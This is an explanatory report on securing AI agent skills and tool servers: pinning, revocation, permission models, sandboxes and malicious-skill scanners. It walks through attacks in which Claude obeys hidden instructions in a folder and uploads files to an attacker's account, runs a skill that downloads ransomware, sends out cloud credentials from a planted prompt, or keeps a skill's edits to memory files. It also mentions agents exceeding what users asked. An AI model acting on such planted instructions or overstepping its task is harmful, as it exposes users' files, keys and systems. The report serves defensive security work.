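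| What changes | Folder's hash now | Result of the check | What the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c1e… | Match | The reviewed folder, page and package |
| One sentence in SKILL.md | b2d0… | No match | Nothing until someone approves the new version |
| Only the web page | 7c1e… | Match | The reviewed folder and an unreviewed page |
| Only the package on PyPI | 7c1e… | Match | The reviewed folder and an unreviewed package |

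The check stops the skill if the publisher edits SKILL.md, even to correct a spelling mistake. The skill still passes if the publisher rewrites the web page to send claims and bank details to a new address, because the folder contains only a link to the page. The check confirms that the folder is the one the company approved, but the company mistakenly treated that approval as covering the page as well.

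Hashes can also fail to protect users if the software doesn't compare them properly. Some plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, a version of the code that the version control system Git identifies by a hash. In September 2026 AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install code other than the pinned commit because they never checked which code they had installed. Even a company that had reviewed and pinned every plugin was therefore exposed. AIR says that marketplaces can't fully fix this because the fault is in the agents' software, and that users need to update their agents.

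### What the remedies cost

Pinning means fixing the exact version of an extension or dependency that the agent may use. A commit hash pins code more reliably than a version label because it identifies one set of files, while a publisher can often move a label to different code. GitHub replaced movable version labels with commit hashes in some of its own build automation and kept the readable version numbers in comments. It also set its update tool to wait three days before proposing new releases.

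Waiting before installing a new release helps only if other people are checking it for malicious code in the meantime. Three days would have been ample time to catch the skills.sh attacker's two PyPI packages, but not the skills themselves, which went unnoticed for weeks.

Pinning also keeps out good changes. If an honest publisher fixes a security hole, users who pinned the faulty version keep running it until someone approves the update. Someone has to watch for fixes, and many individual users won't. A skill that handles payments or logs in to other services needs more attention than one that only formats documents, which may be safe for years without an update.

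A lockfile records the exact version of every package a program downloads, usually with a hash, including the packages that those packages need. Without one, a skill that pins its only direct dependency can still receive new code through that package's own dependencies. uv can produce a lockfile for a single script. If the lockfile is in the skill's folder, the folder's hash covers it, so a changed package list requires a new approval. A lockfile doesn't prevent changes to web pages or remote tool servers.

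When a skill relies on instructions from a web page, the most dependable remedy is to copy them into the skill's references folder and have the agent read the copy. The reviewer then sees the same text as the agent, and the hash covers it. The format makes this easy because reference files take up no context until the agent opens them. However, the copy can go out of date, so if a service changes its interface, the skill may fail until its author publishes a new version. That failure is at least visible, unlike a quiet change to a web page.

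Some skills can't work from copies, such as a currency skill that needs today's exchange rates. Such a skill can bundle exact instructions for using the rates, so that the agent can treat the page only as data. This restores some of the protection that skills otherwise lose, because models are much better at ignoring instructions in fetched data than at resisting them in a skill. This approach doesn't suit a skill like AIR's, which told the agent to take its set-up steps from the page.

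Renewed consent means asking the user to approve an extension again whenever it changes. This respects the user's original decision, but someone with 30 skills that each change twice a month would see about two requests a day. Almost all would concern harmless edits, so the user would probably start accepting requests without reading them. SafeDep lists this approval fatigue among the weaknesses that a malicious script can exploit.

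Software could prompt users for review less often by ignoring small changes, but an edit as small as deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction in a skill. Some changes, such as a new script, a new web address or a request for another tool, deserve a prominent warning wherever they occur. For ordinary edits, showing only the words that changed would at least make the review shorter.

An organisation can reduce the burden further by having one person carefully review each update for all its employees, which is more useful than having every employee click "approve". The Hacker News similarly recommends that all new skills come through one source the organisation controls and be checked again whenever anything changes. People who install skills at home have no such reviewer, so their best default is to keep the approved version and update only when they have a reason to.

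### Withdrawing an approval

Revocation means withdrawing an earlier approval so that software that relied on it stops using the extension. It requires a notice identifying the bad extension and a way to get that notice to every affected computer. The software on each computer must then check for these notices and refuse to load any extension they list.

Removing a skill from a registry stops new users from installing it there, but usually doesn't affect copies already installed. Installation copies the skill's folder to the user's disk, and the agent loads it from there without checking whether the registry still lists it. This is why TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* said people had to delete the July 2026 skills by hand even after the takedown. By contrast, Google can disable a malicious Chrome extension on computers that already have it,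 because Chrome keeps checking installed extensions against information from Google.

Revocation also has to deal with copies under other names. Quasa's *Agent Skills Reached 3.8 Million Files* (2026) describes GitSkills, a dataset that Giuseppe Destefanis and colleagues collected in July from 282,200 public GitHub repositories. Of its 3,797,117 SKILL.md files, 50.5% are exact copies, leaving 1,877,981 distinct texts. That is far higher than the 0.52% of SkillsMP records that had a matching hash, perhaps because GitSkills counts every copy in every repository.

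A notice that names only one publisher's skill would miss copies in other people's repositories. A notice that gives the hash of SKILL.md would match every exact copy, but not a copy with even one character changed. If SKILL.md is harmless and the danger is in a separate guide, as with the fake Paperclip skills, blocking that hash could also disable the genuine skill the file was copied from.

Pinning can make revocation more important. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.16 would have kept that malicious version indefinitely, even if the publisher had released a clean one the next day. Software should therefore check for revocation every time it loads an extension, even if the hash still matches. A matching hash confirms that somebody approved these files, but the approver may since have learned that the approval was a mistake.

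When a skill does harm by sending agents to a malicious web page, taking down the page can protect every installed copy of the skill at once. But the installed copies still send agents to that address, so if the registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and post new instructions.

Whoever controls a revocation list can also disable honest extensions, by mistake or on purpose, so publishers need a quick way to appeal. The software's designers must also decide what an agent does when it can't reach the list. If it refuses to load any extensions, a network fault can stop people's work, but if it loads them all, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked skill running. A reasonable compromise is to accept a recent saved copy of the list for ordinary skills and require a current one for skills that can spend money or read passwords.

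## What an installed extension is allowed to do

### Declared scope and the consent gap

A hash check confirms that an agent is loading the files somebody approved, but it doesn't limit what those files can make the agent do. A skill for making animated GIFs only needs to read a few images and write one file, but the agent that runs it can often read and delete all the user's documents, start other programs and connect to the internet.

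An extension's declared scope, D, is the set of actions listed in its declaration as necessary. The agent's action set, A, contains every action that the agent's software and the operating system allow it to take while the extension is active. Users who believe the declaration expect the extension to stay within D, but installing it permits everything in A. The consent gap is A minus D, the actions that are possible but undeclared. For the GIF skill, the gap includes reading saved passwords and encrypting the user's files.

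A fuller declaration narrows the gap between what an extension declares and what it can do. This informs the user but leaves an attacker as powerful as before. Enforcement narrows the gap by blocking undeclared actions, and closes it if the software blocks all of them. The extension can still do harm through declared actions, for example if a backup skill copies files to the wrong server. Two declared actions can also be harmful in combination. A skill may need to read a key to log in to one service and to contact another service for data, but sending the key to the second service would be theft. A list of separate actions doesn't show which combinations are harmful.

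### The GIF skill that delivered ransomware

*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a December 2025 demonstration by the network security company Cato Networks, which added one small function to a copy of GIF Creator, an open-source skill by Anthropic. The function appeared to process the finished image, but it fetched a script from an outside server and ran it. In a controlled test environment, the script started MedusaLocker, a real ransomware program, which encrypted the files there.

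| Question | Answer in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| What did the user approve? | A GIF skill whose visible code looked safe |
| What did the approval permit? | Reading and writing files, downloading and running more code, and opening network connections |
| What did the model see? | The skill's own code, but not the script it would download |
| What ran? | The skill, the downloaded script and the ransomware |

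The user got no second prompt or warning. Claude had reviewed the skill's code before running it, according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), but the harmful part was still on the outside server. The visible code did download and run a program, which a GIF maker has little reason to do. A strict reviewer could have rejected the skill for that alone. But many legitimate scripts also download things, so applying that rule everywhere would exclude a lot of useful skills.

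Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025. Anthropic replied that skills are meant to execute code and that users are responsible for running only trusted ones. It also pointed to its warning that "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill". Anthropic is right about the design, since skills that couldn't run code would be much less useful. But the warning mentions code from the skill, and the ransomware came from elsewhere, so even a careful reader wouldn't learn that the approval also covered code that neither they nor Claude had seen.

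The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how common it is. A victim would first have to install the altered copy, and the outcome would depend on what the agent's environment allows. Cherny recommends running Claude Code in a sandbox or virtual machine with limited access to files and the network. The function in the demonstration would have had nothing to run without a connection to the outside server.

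### Why a declaration may not bind

A ChatGPT plugin could use only the operations listed in its manifest. Li and colleagues call plugins the only widely deployed extension mechanism whose declaration limited what an extension could do. A skill doesn't have to declare anything. They argue that nobody has stated what a skill needs, so neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough for it.

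The optional allowed-tools field is the closest thing a skill has to a declaration of what it may do. Despite its name, the Agent Skills specification defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and doesn't require an agent to block any others. Claude Code runs the listed tools without asking the user and keeps every other tool available under the user's normal settings, according to Anthropic's current documentation. A skill that lists only the file-reading tool can still get the agent to run shell commands, though the user may see a prompt first. If the skill also lists the shell, those commands run without a prompt.

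So the field leaves A unchanged and enlarges the part of A that the agent can use without asking. This is nearly the reverse of a phone permission, where an app that doesn't request the camera can't use it. The skill's author, who may be the attacker, decides which prompts the user won't see. Claude Code applies the field even in an unattended run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. The approval lapses when the user sends the next message, which limits the risk somewhat, though a single run is enough for ransomware.

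The same field has had different effects at different times. Evans (2026), in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, found that Claude Code ran a pre-approved network command without a permission prompt, whereas earlier researchers had found that the prompt still appeared. Evans, who works for the AI security company HiddenLayer, also found that the skill pages on ClawHub and skills.sh didn't show the field, so users had to open the raw SKILL.md file to learn which prompts the skill would remove.

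In Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build their own agents, allowed-tools also pre-approves tools without restricting the rest, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The SDK also lets a developer list the skills that Claude may invoke. Claude isn't shown the other skills, but it can still reach their files on disk with its file-reading and shell tools.

Claude Code has a field, disallowed-tools, that takes tools away. It helps a careful author prevent accidents, but a malicious author will leave it out. Deny rules in the user's own settings protect better because they apply to every skill. An organisation can also configure recent versions of Claude Code to ignore allowed-tools in personal and project skills.

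Claude Code lets skill authors embed commands that run before the model reads the skill. Each command's output replaces the command in the skill's text, for instance to insert a list of recent changes to a project. Claude Code checks these commands against the permission rules but never prompts the user. The model can't refuse them because it receives only their output. Users can turn the feature off for most skills, and Claude Code already blocks embedded commands from running on the user's machine when a skill comes from the user's online Claude account.

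Even if agents treated allowed-tools as a strict limit, it would be too coarse. grith's *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* points out that the field names tools but not the files, servers or passwords that a skill may use them on. A PDF formatter that reads one document and a deployment helper that reads cloud passwords could list the same reading tool. grith has an interest in this argument because it sells a program that enforces such limits, but anyone can check the argument against the specification.

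grith proposes that a skill should request specific files, servers, programs and secrets, and that the agent's software should grant only what the operator also permits. If P is the set of actions the operator permits, the skill gets the overlap of D and P. A dishonest author then gains nothing by requesting everything, provided the operator has chosen P with care.

### Approval for each action

The simplest way to limit an agent is to ask the user before it does anything risky. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before changing a file, running a shell command or opening a network connection. In its current Manual mode, it checks each action against the user's deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore blocks even a command that a narrower rule allows. Anthropic stresses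 that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so text in a skill can't override them.

Permission prompts can catch harm that no rule anticipated, but only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests from an honest agent should be approved, and it doesn't show how often users approve hostile requests. If they approved those at the same rate, an attack that needed three separate approvals would get all three about 80% of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93), though attentive users should approve hostile requests less often.

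Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. This may catch a slow mistake, such as an agent editing the wrong files, but a script can send out a password before anyone reacts.

Anthropic has since added an auto mode in which a classifier, a separate model trained to spot risky actions, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It catches roughly 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. This helps a tired user, but about one case in six still gets through, and the figure doesn't measure attacks by skills.

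Asking the user to approve each action fails when the approval prompt doesn't show the harmful part, as in the GIF demonstration. It also fails when someone tricks the user into giving the harmful instruction. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send out the colleague's cloud login details. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude had little reason to treat it as suspicious.

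### Permissions by capability, as on phones

A phone app declares that it uses the camera or the user's contacts, and the operating system blocks access until the user agrees. The user makes one decision about a whole type of action instead of answering a prompt each time. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this permission model to skills.

In SkillGuard, each skill has a manifest listing the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or opening web pages. The manifest marks each capability as allowed, denied or requiring the user's approval, and can add limits such as "only inside the project folder". When the agent tries to use a tool, SkillGuard works out which capability the call needs, checks it against the current permissions and denies anything that nobody has authorised. For a sensitive capability, the user can approve one action, approve the capability for the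 session or refuse.

Shell commands are harder to check, because one command can start a script that does almost anything. Before a command runs, SkillGuard uses a small model to work out which capabilities the command and any script it mentions need. This should expose a download inside a GIF script. But the check depends on the model's judgement, so it is less certain than a phone's block on the camera, which the operating system enforces whatever the app's code looks like.

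Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with attacks from the Skill-Inject benchmark in three coding agents. The attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions whose harm depends on context, and from 36.7% to 18.0% for plainly harmful ones. Gemini CLI and Claude Code completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and Codex CLI completed slightly fewer. Token use rose by 24.7% on average. Running time sometimes fell because SkillGuard stopped an attack early.

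Cutting successful attacks by 41–51% is worthwhile, but almost one in five attacks still worked. Pan and colleagues conclude that some high-risk permissions need finer limits, such as a list of approved destinations. For example, a skill that backs up presentations legitimately needs to read files and send them over the network, but permission for "network access" lets it send them to an attacker's server as well as the company's.

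They also tested their list of permissions on 1,260 real skills from all 63 categories on SkillsMP. It covered 99.93% of the protected resources that the skills used, such as files, source code and web pages, so the list is nearly complete, at least for skills like these. It is not yet known whether skill authors would write honest and narrow manifests, since requesting more permissions than a skill needs helps them avoid complaints that it doesn't work.

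Phones also run each app separately, so the operating system can identify which app is requesting the contacts. Skills share one context and act through the same agent. If one skill may read private files, another may use the network, and the software pools their permissions, a hostile instruction in either skill can have the agent do both. grith acknowledges that its own product has part of this problem, because it attributes every action to the agent and can't identify which skill caused it.

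Tool servers are easier to isolate than skills because each one is a separate program. Pan and colleagues describe AgentBound, which gives MCP servers an Android-style permission manifest and enforces it while they run. AgentBound doesn't cover instructions that reach the agent through a skill.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. The program can't cross it, whatever instructions the model has read. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox that limits the file and network access of shell commands run by Claude Code.

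By default, the sandbox lets commands read files, but it lets them write only inside the project folder and blocks network access. Both limits are needed because a hostile script with network access could send away any file it can read, and one that could write anywhere could alter the system's own files. Anthropic gives the second risk as a reason for the file limit. Permission prompts fell by 84% because users no longer have to approve every command inside the sandbox. With fewer prompts, users might read the ones they still get.

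Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so asking them to approve one would achieve little. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own configuration folder. The user's main login details stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside it can't steal them. Ransomware inside it could still encrypt the chosen folder, unless the user had made that folder read-only.

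Cowork also shows how data can leave through a connection that the network filter permits. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its filter allowed that address. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

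Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there, so one new entry on the list can add many actions to the set A. Anthropic fixed this case with a check that accepts only the session's own login token, so an attacker's key no longer works. But the same problem exists for any site where strangers can hold accounts, including popular services for sharing code or files, and an organisation can't easily build a check for each one.

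Developers may also loosen a sandbox for practical reasons. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, because some need to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats such a server like any other software the user installs. The virtual machine therefore restricts a skill's scripts but not a local tool server.

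Isolation also makes attacks harder for defenders to detect. Companies often run monitoring software on employees' computers, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's account because sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, and he finds it hard to know how far to trust them without it.

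### Rules for tool calls, and what MCP authorisation adds

A sandbox can block a connection to a bank, but it can't distinguish a payment of €20 from one of €20,000. Programmable privilege rules can, because they check the details of each tool call. Pan and colleagues describe Progent, a 2025 system that places such rules between the agent and its tools. An operator might write a rule that permits payments of up to €200 to people on the staff list. The same call is always allowed or blocked in the same way, whatever text is in the model's context.

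These rules work best with tools that have a narrow purpose and clearly labelled parameters, and badly with a shell, where one program can be started in many ways. Anthropic warns that rules about a command's arguments are fragile and don't form a security boundary around a program, and it recommends the sandbox for users who need a firm limit. This is a serious limitation because many skills depend on shell scripts. A payment rule also can't verify that an expense claim for €150 is genuine.

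MiniScope, another research system, tries to reduce the work of writing the rules for applications such as email and calendars. It uses the way an application groups its operations to find a small set of permissions that covers the user's task, then requests those. For example, an email assistant could get permission to read messages but not to delete them. This doesn't help when the task itself needs a dangerous permission, because an assistant that can send email on the user's behalf can also send a harmful one.

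CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, controls how information moves between actions. One model writes a short program based only on the user's request. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text, and the system tracks where each value came from. It can then refuse to send a value from a private file to an unapproved recipient, even if reading the file and sending a message are both allowed. A simple list of permissions would not block that combination. But like other designs that take the plan from the user's request, CaMeL fits skills poorly. If a skill's steps can shape the program, a hostile skill can shape it too, and the remaining protection depends on how strict the rules are about where information can go.

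MCP's own authorisation rules are narrower and control access to tool servers. When a server is on the web, the user can log in and give the agent application a token, a temporary credential that may be limited to certain operations. The server can then check that a request comes from somebody entitled to make it, which protects the service and the user's account from strangers.

MCP's login process doesn't show whether a server is honest or whether its tool descriptions are accurate. A server can accept a valid token, do what the agent asked and also keep a copy of the data. The login process also doesn't restrict which files and networks a local tool server can reach.

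### The same harms under each model

The table applies the four permission models to three attacks: the GIF demonstration, the Cowork upload, and postmark-mcp's hidden copying of users' emails. Nobody has tested all of these combinations, so the answers are inferred from how each model works.

| Permission model | GIF skill fetches ransomware | Upload to an attacker's account at an approved address | Server secretly copies emails |
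|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Missed | Caught only by a very attentive user | Missed |
| Permissions by capability | Stopped if the check finds the undeclared download | Missed if the permission covers the whole address | Missed |
| Operating-system sandbox | Stopped if the network is closed | Missed without a check on the account | Missed |
| Rules for tool calls | Missed once a rule allows the script | Stopped if a rule fixes the account | Missed |

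None of the models would have caught the email server, because it added the hidden recipient in its own code. The copies travelled through the same email service as the originals, so limiting which network addresses the server could contact wouldn't have stopped them. An email service could catch this by showing the user every recipient, but that check would have to run outside the extension.

### Authority before consent and after removal

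All these models assume that the user's decision comes first. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe three flaws they found in Claude Code that broke this assumption or applied the user's consent to more than the user had agreed to. Each flaw involved settings that can be stored in a project's files so that a team shares one configuration. Anyone who can change the project can change these settings, and a developer who copies the project receives them.

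In one case, the settings made Claude Code run a command at startup. A dialog first asked whether the user trusted the folder and said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers clicked yes and expected another prompt before anything ran, but the command ran immediately. Anthropic changed the dialog to give a clearer warning.

CVE-2025-59536 was more serious because it gave the user no choice. The project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, and Claude Code started them before the user had answered the trust dialog. In the test, a harmless calculator program opened on top of the dialog before the user had approved anything.

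The last flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a project redirect Claude Code's messages to another server. The program sent messages before the user answered the dialog, and every message included the API key for the user's Anthropic account. An attacker with that key could run up charges. The researchers also showed they could read and write files a team shares through the same account workspace.

ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the severity of CVE-2025-59536 at 8.7 out of 10 and CVE-2026-21852 at 5.3. The lower score may understate the harm to a team, because a stolen key can open everyone's shared files, whereas a command run on one computer affects that computer first. A stolen key also keeps working after Claude Code is closed, until somebody revokes it.

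Anthropic fixed all three flaws before Check Point published them on 25 February 2026. Project tool servers no longer start, and messages no longer go out, until the user agrees. Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-21852 two months after the researchers reported it. It now advises developers of similar products to treat a newly opened project like a request from a stranger on the internet.

A permission can also last longer than the user expects. If a user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. The user may have meant to approve the command for one skill, but the rule also covers any later skill that uses it. However, Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

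A skill's allowed-tools approvals end when the user sends their next message, but its instructions stay in the conversation. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary and adds back the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to a total limit. A hostile instruction can therefore influence the agent many messages after the user ran the skill.

Agents store instructions and facts, such as how to test a project or what a user prefers, in memory files that they load at the start of each session. Evans found that a skill could change a project's memory without a permission prompt, and that the change kept affecting the agent's work after the skill was deleted. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, and thinks agents will need better checks on what they load at startup.

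Uninstalling a malicious extension is therefore only part of removing it. The user also has to check memory and settings for changes, delete saved permission rules, and replace any keys the extension could have read. If the extension is a skill from the user's online Claude account, the user has to turn it off there too, because otherwise Claude Code downloads the deleted skill again at the next synchronisation.

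### Containment and identity

There is a strong case for prioritizing containment over identity when an extension has a narrow job. A GIF maker doesn't need the network or the user's passwords, and if it can't reach the passwords, it can't steal them, whoever signed it. Containment also protects against an honest author's mistakes and a model's bad judgement. In Anthropic's test with the deceived employee, knowing who had written the prompt wouldn't have helped, because it came from a real user. A closed network or a sandbox that hid the login details would have stopped the theft.

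Approval fatigue strengthens the case for sandboxing. Every permission model requires some decisions from the user, but a sandbox replaces many small ones with a few larger ones. Users may make the larger decisions carelessly too, and someone who opens the whole network because one skill failed removes most of the protection. Because many people will never change the settings, sensible defaults matter more than detailed menus.

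The case is much weaker for extensions that need broad access. An email server has to read email, and a deployment tool has to change live systems. Their declared scope D already includes enough to cause serious harm, so closing the gap between A and D achieves little. Agents' access is also growing. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have refused a year earlier.

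Some extensions ask for more access than they need. An agent that only answers questions about a database can use a read-only login, and an email assistant can write drafts for the user to send. Limiting access in this way often takes less work than investigating an author. But when an extension must both read private data and act on it, whoever decides whether to trust it needs evidence about who released it and how it behaves.

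## What scanning and behavioural testing can establish

Users can rarely find out who released an extension, but they can often find an assessment of its behaviour, because the larger registries now scan the skills they list. ClawHub automatically publishes skills that look harmless, adds a warning label to suspicious ones, and blocks those it considers malicious, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The registry also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called this "one layer" of defence and promised more.

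### Three kinds of inspection

The simplest scanners look for fixed patterns, such as the hash of a known malicious file, a suspicious phrase, or a code structure like a script that reads a password file and then opens a network connection. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, surveyed nine skill scanners. Five relied on patterns alone, three combined patterns with a language model, and one used only a language model. Pattern checks are fast, need little compute, and give the same result every time. But they check only what the files look like, so a harmless script can match a pattern by accident, and a harmful instruction in new words may match nothing.

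Some scanners give a skill's files to a language model and ask what the skill does. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which reads SKILL.md and then the scripts and other files it refers to. The model reports whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, accesses sensitive data, uses the network or contains instructions that could lead an agent to act unsafely. A model can recognise a suspicious request however it is phrased, and can compare it with the skill's stated purpose. However, the model predicts the skill's behaviour without running it, and relies on text written by the skill's own author. Some tools also read only part of a skill. *SkillScreen* (2026), for example, scores the written instructions and sends skills with high scores to a human reviewer, but leaves harm that exists only in bundled code to other tools.

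Sandbox testing means running the skill in an isolated environment and recording what happens. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports tests in which fake API keys and login keys were planted in each environment, and network traffic, system calls and file changes were monitored. If a fake key turns up in outgoing traffic, something in that run has taken it, however innocent the skill's text is. But a sandbox can only record effects that occur during the run, which this study limited to 60 seconds.

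None of these methods can reach the code of a tool server that runs on someone else's computer.

### Catching more malicious skills means flagging more honest ones

A scanner's usefulness depends on its detection rate (the share of malicious skills it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of benign skills it flags). *MalSkillBench* measured both with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

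| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

A registry that blocked everything Sentry's scanner flagged would keep out nearly all the malicious skills in this set, but also almost a quarter of the harmless ones. VirusTotal raised only four false alarms but missed nearly four in five malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* attributes such misses to the fact that signature-based scanners detect short, explicit signs of malware, while the harmful step in a malicious skill is often written in ordinary prose as a plausible prerequisite.

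Detection rates depend on the test set and configuration as much as on the scanner. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of 622 real malicious skills in one of Ji and colleagues' tests, without a language model, but only 64.0% of 150 synthetic ones. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), it caught 10 of 65 malicious skills, or 15%, and flagged none of the 13 benign ones. Because configuration affects the results, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) treats the scanner as two separate tools, one with the language model and one without. A vendor's detection rate is of little use without a description of the test.

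Some tests are also easier than real use. Attackers often publish dozens of near-identical skills, so if a detector is trained on some copies and tested on others, it can score well just by recognising the family. MaliciousSkillBench, the benchmark *SkillScreen* uses, sorts its malicious skills into 4,575 families and offers a version of the test that never splits a family between training and testing.

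The attention-based detector, which picks out a few passages of a skill and judges those, found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills (83%), compared with 81 (62%) for a model that judged the full text. The true detection rates are probably lower for both, because the 131 don't include malicious skills that both methods missed.

### What the prevalence figures count

Reports about how many skills are dangerous often present scanner output as a count of attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two registries and analysed 31,132 of them. According to SafeDep, the analysis covered 14 patterns of prompt injection, data theft, privilege escalation and supply-chain risk. *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by an overlapping team, used the same registries but ran the suspicious skills. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in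 *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, audited 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from three registries and GitHub and compared several scanners on parts of the collection.

| Study | Number examined | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | 26.1% | At least one weakness |
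| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 0.16% | Malicious after a sandbox run and human review |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | 36.82% | At least one flaw |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | 13.4% | At least one critical flag |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | 1.9% | Malicious after human review |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 skills | 31.0% | Flagged by at least one of five scanners |
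| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 skills | 0.12% | Flagged by all five |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | 0.52% | Still suspicious in the context of the repository |

The 26.1% and 0.16% figures come from the same registries but differ by a factor of about 160, mostly because the researchers counted different things. In the later study, pattern matching and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The team ran all of them, and 762 triggered an alert. Two researchers separately reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate programs that handle sensitive tasks, such as password managers and security-testing tools. The registries later removed all 157 malicious skills.

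The 0.16% rate is a minimum because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. In a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, it also found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that share holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the study missed about 78 more attacks. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within 60 seconds, so the true number could be much higher. More than half of the confirmed skills came from one attacker, so a single attacker can double the rate.

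Sources disagree about how many malicious skills the Snyk audit found. The headline of Snyk's blog post gave a figure of 1,467 malicious payloads, and other papers cite the post under that title. In the original report, 1,467 is the number of skills with at least one flaw, though the wording is unclear on whether this includes skills with only critical flaws. The report lists 76 confirmed malicious skills, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues repeat that number in a later version. It is again a minimum, because the team didn't have time to review everything its detectors flagged. The headline also put prompt injection at 36%, but in the report the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

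Holzbauer and colleagues found that the share of skills that fail a scan depends heavily on the scanner. On ClawHub, Cisco's scanner failed 16.74% of skills and the registry's own scanner failed 41.93%. On skills.sh, the rates ranged from 3.79% to 27.28%. At least one of five scanners flagged 8,402 skills, and 6,032 of these were flagged by only one. VirusTotal failed 36.20% of the ClawHub skills in this study but flagged only 0.1% of the benign skills in *MalSkillBench*, probably because ClawHub's version includes VirusTotal's language-model review, whereas *MalSkillBench* describes VirusTotal as a signature-based service.

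The 0.52% is the share of already flagged skills that still looked suspicious after a further check, not the share of all 238,180 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues took the cases outside ClawHub that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 review had flagged, and sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and the repository it came from. They could analyse 2,887. A model then checked whether each skill fitted the surrounding project, for instance whether the project's documentation and code served the same purpose. Only 15 pairs remained suspicious. Two people separately reviewed 18 of the flagged repositories and found all of them benign.

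This is good evidence that many flags are false alarms, but repository context can also mislead. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills copied a real project's entire repository, so the skills would have fitted the code around them well. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a convincing repository, and describe their result as a way to decide which alerts to examine first.

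Flagged skills look more widespread when counted by repository. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of skills on skills.sh, but 45.89% of repositories contained a flagged skill, as did 61.40% of the most-installed repositories. A repository with more skills has more chances to contain a flagged one. If flags were random, a repository with five skills would have a 66% chance of containing at least one.

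In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA found similar disagreement when they compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skill versions. All three agreed in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of flags came from a single scanner. The tools disagree partly because they look for different things. Most skills with a final verdict of malicious got it for malware in their bundled code, which SkillSpector largely doesn't cover because it analyses risky agent behaviour. Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are.

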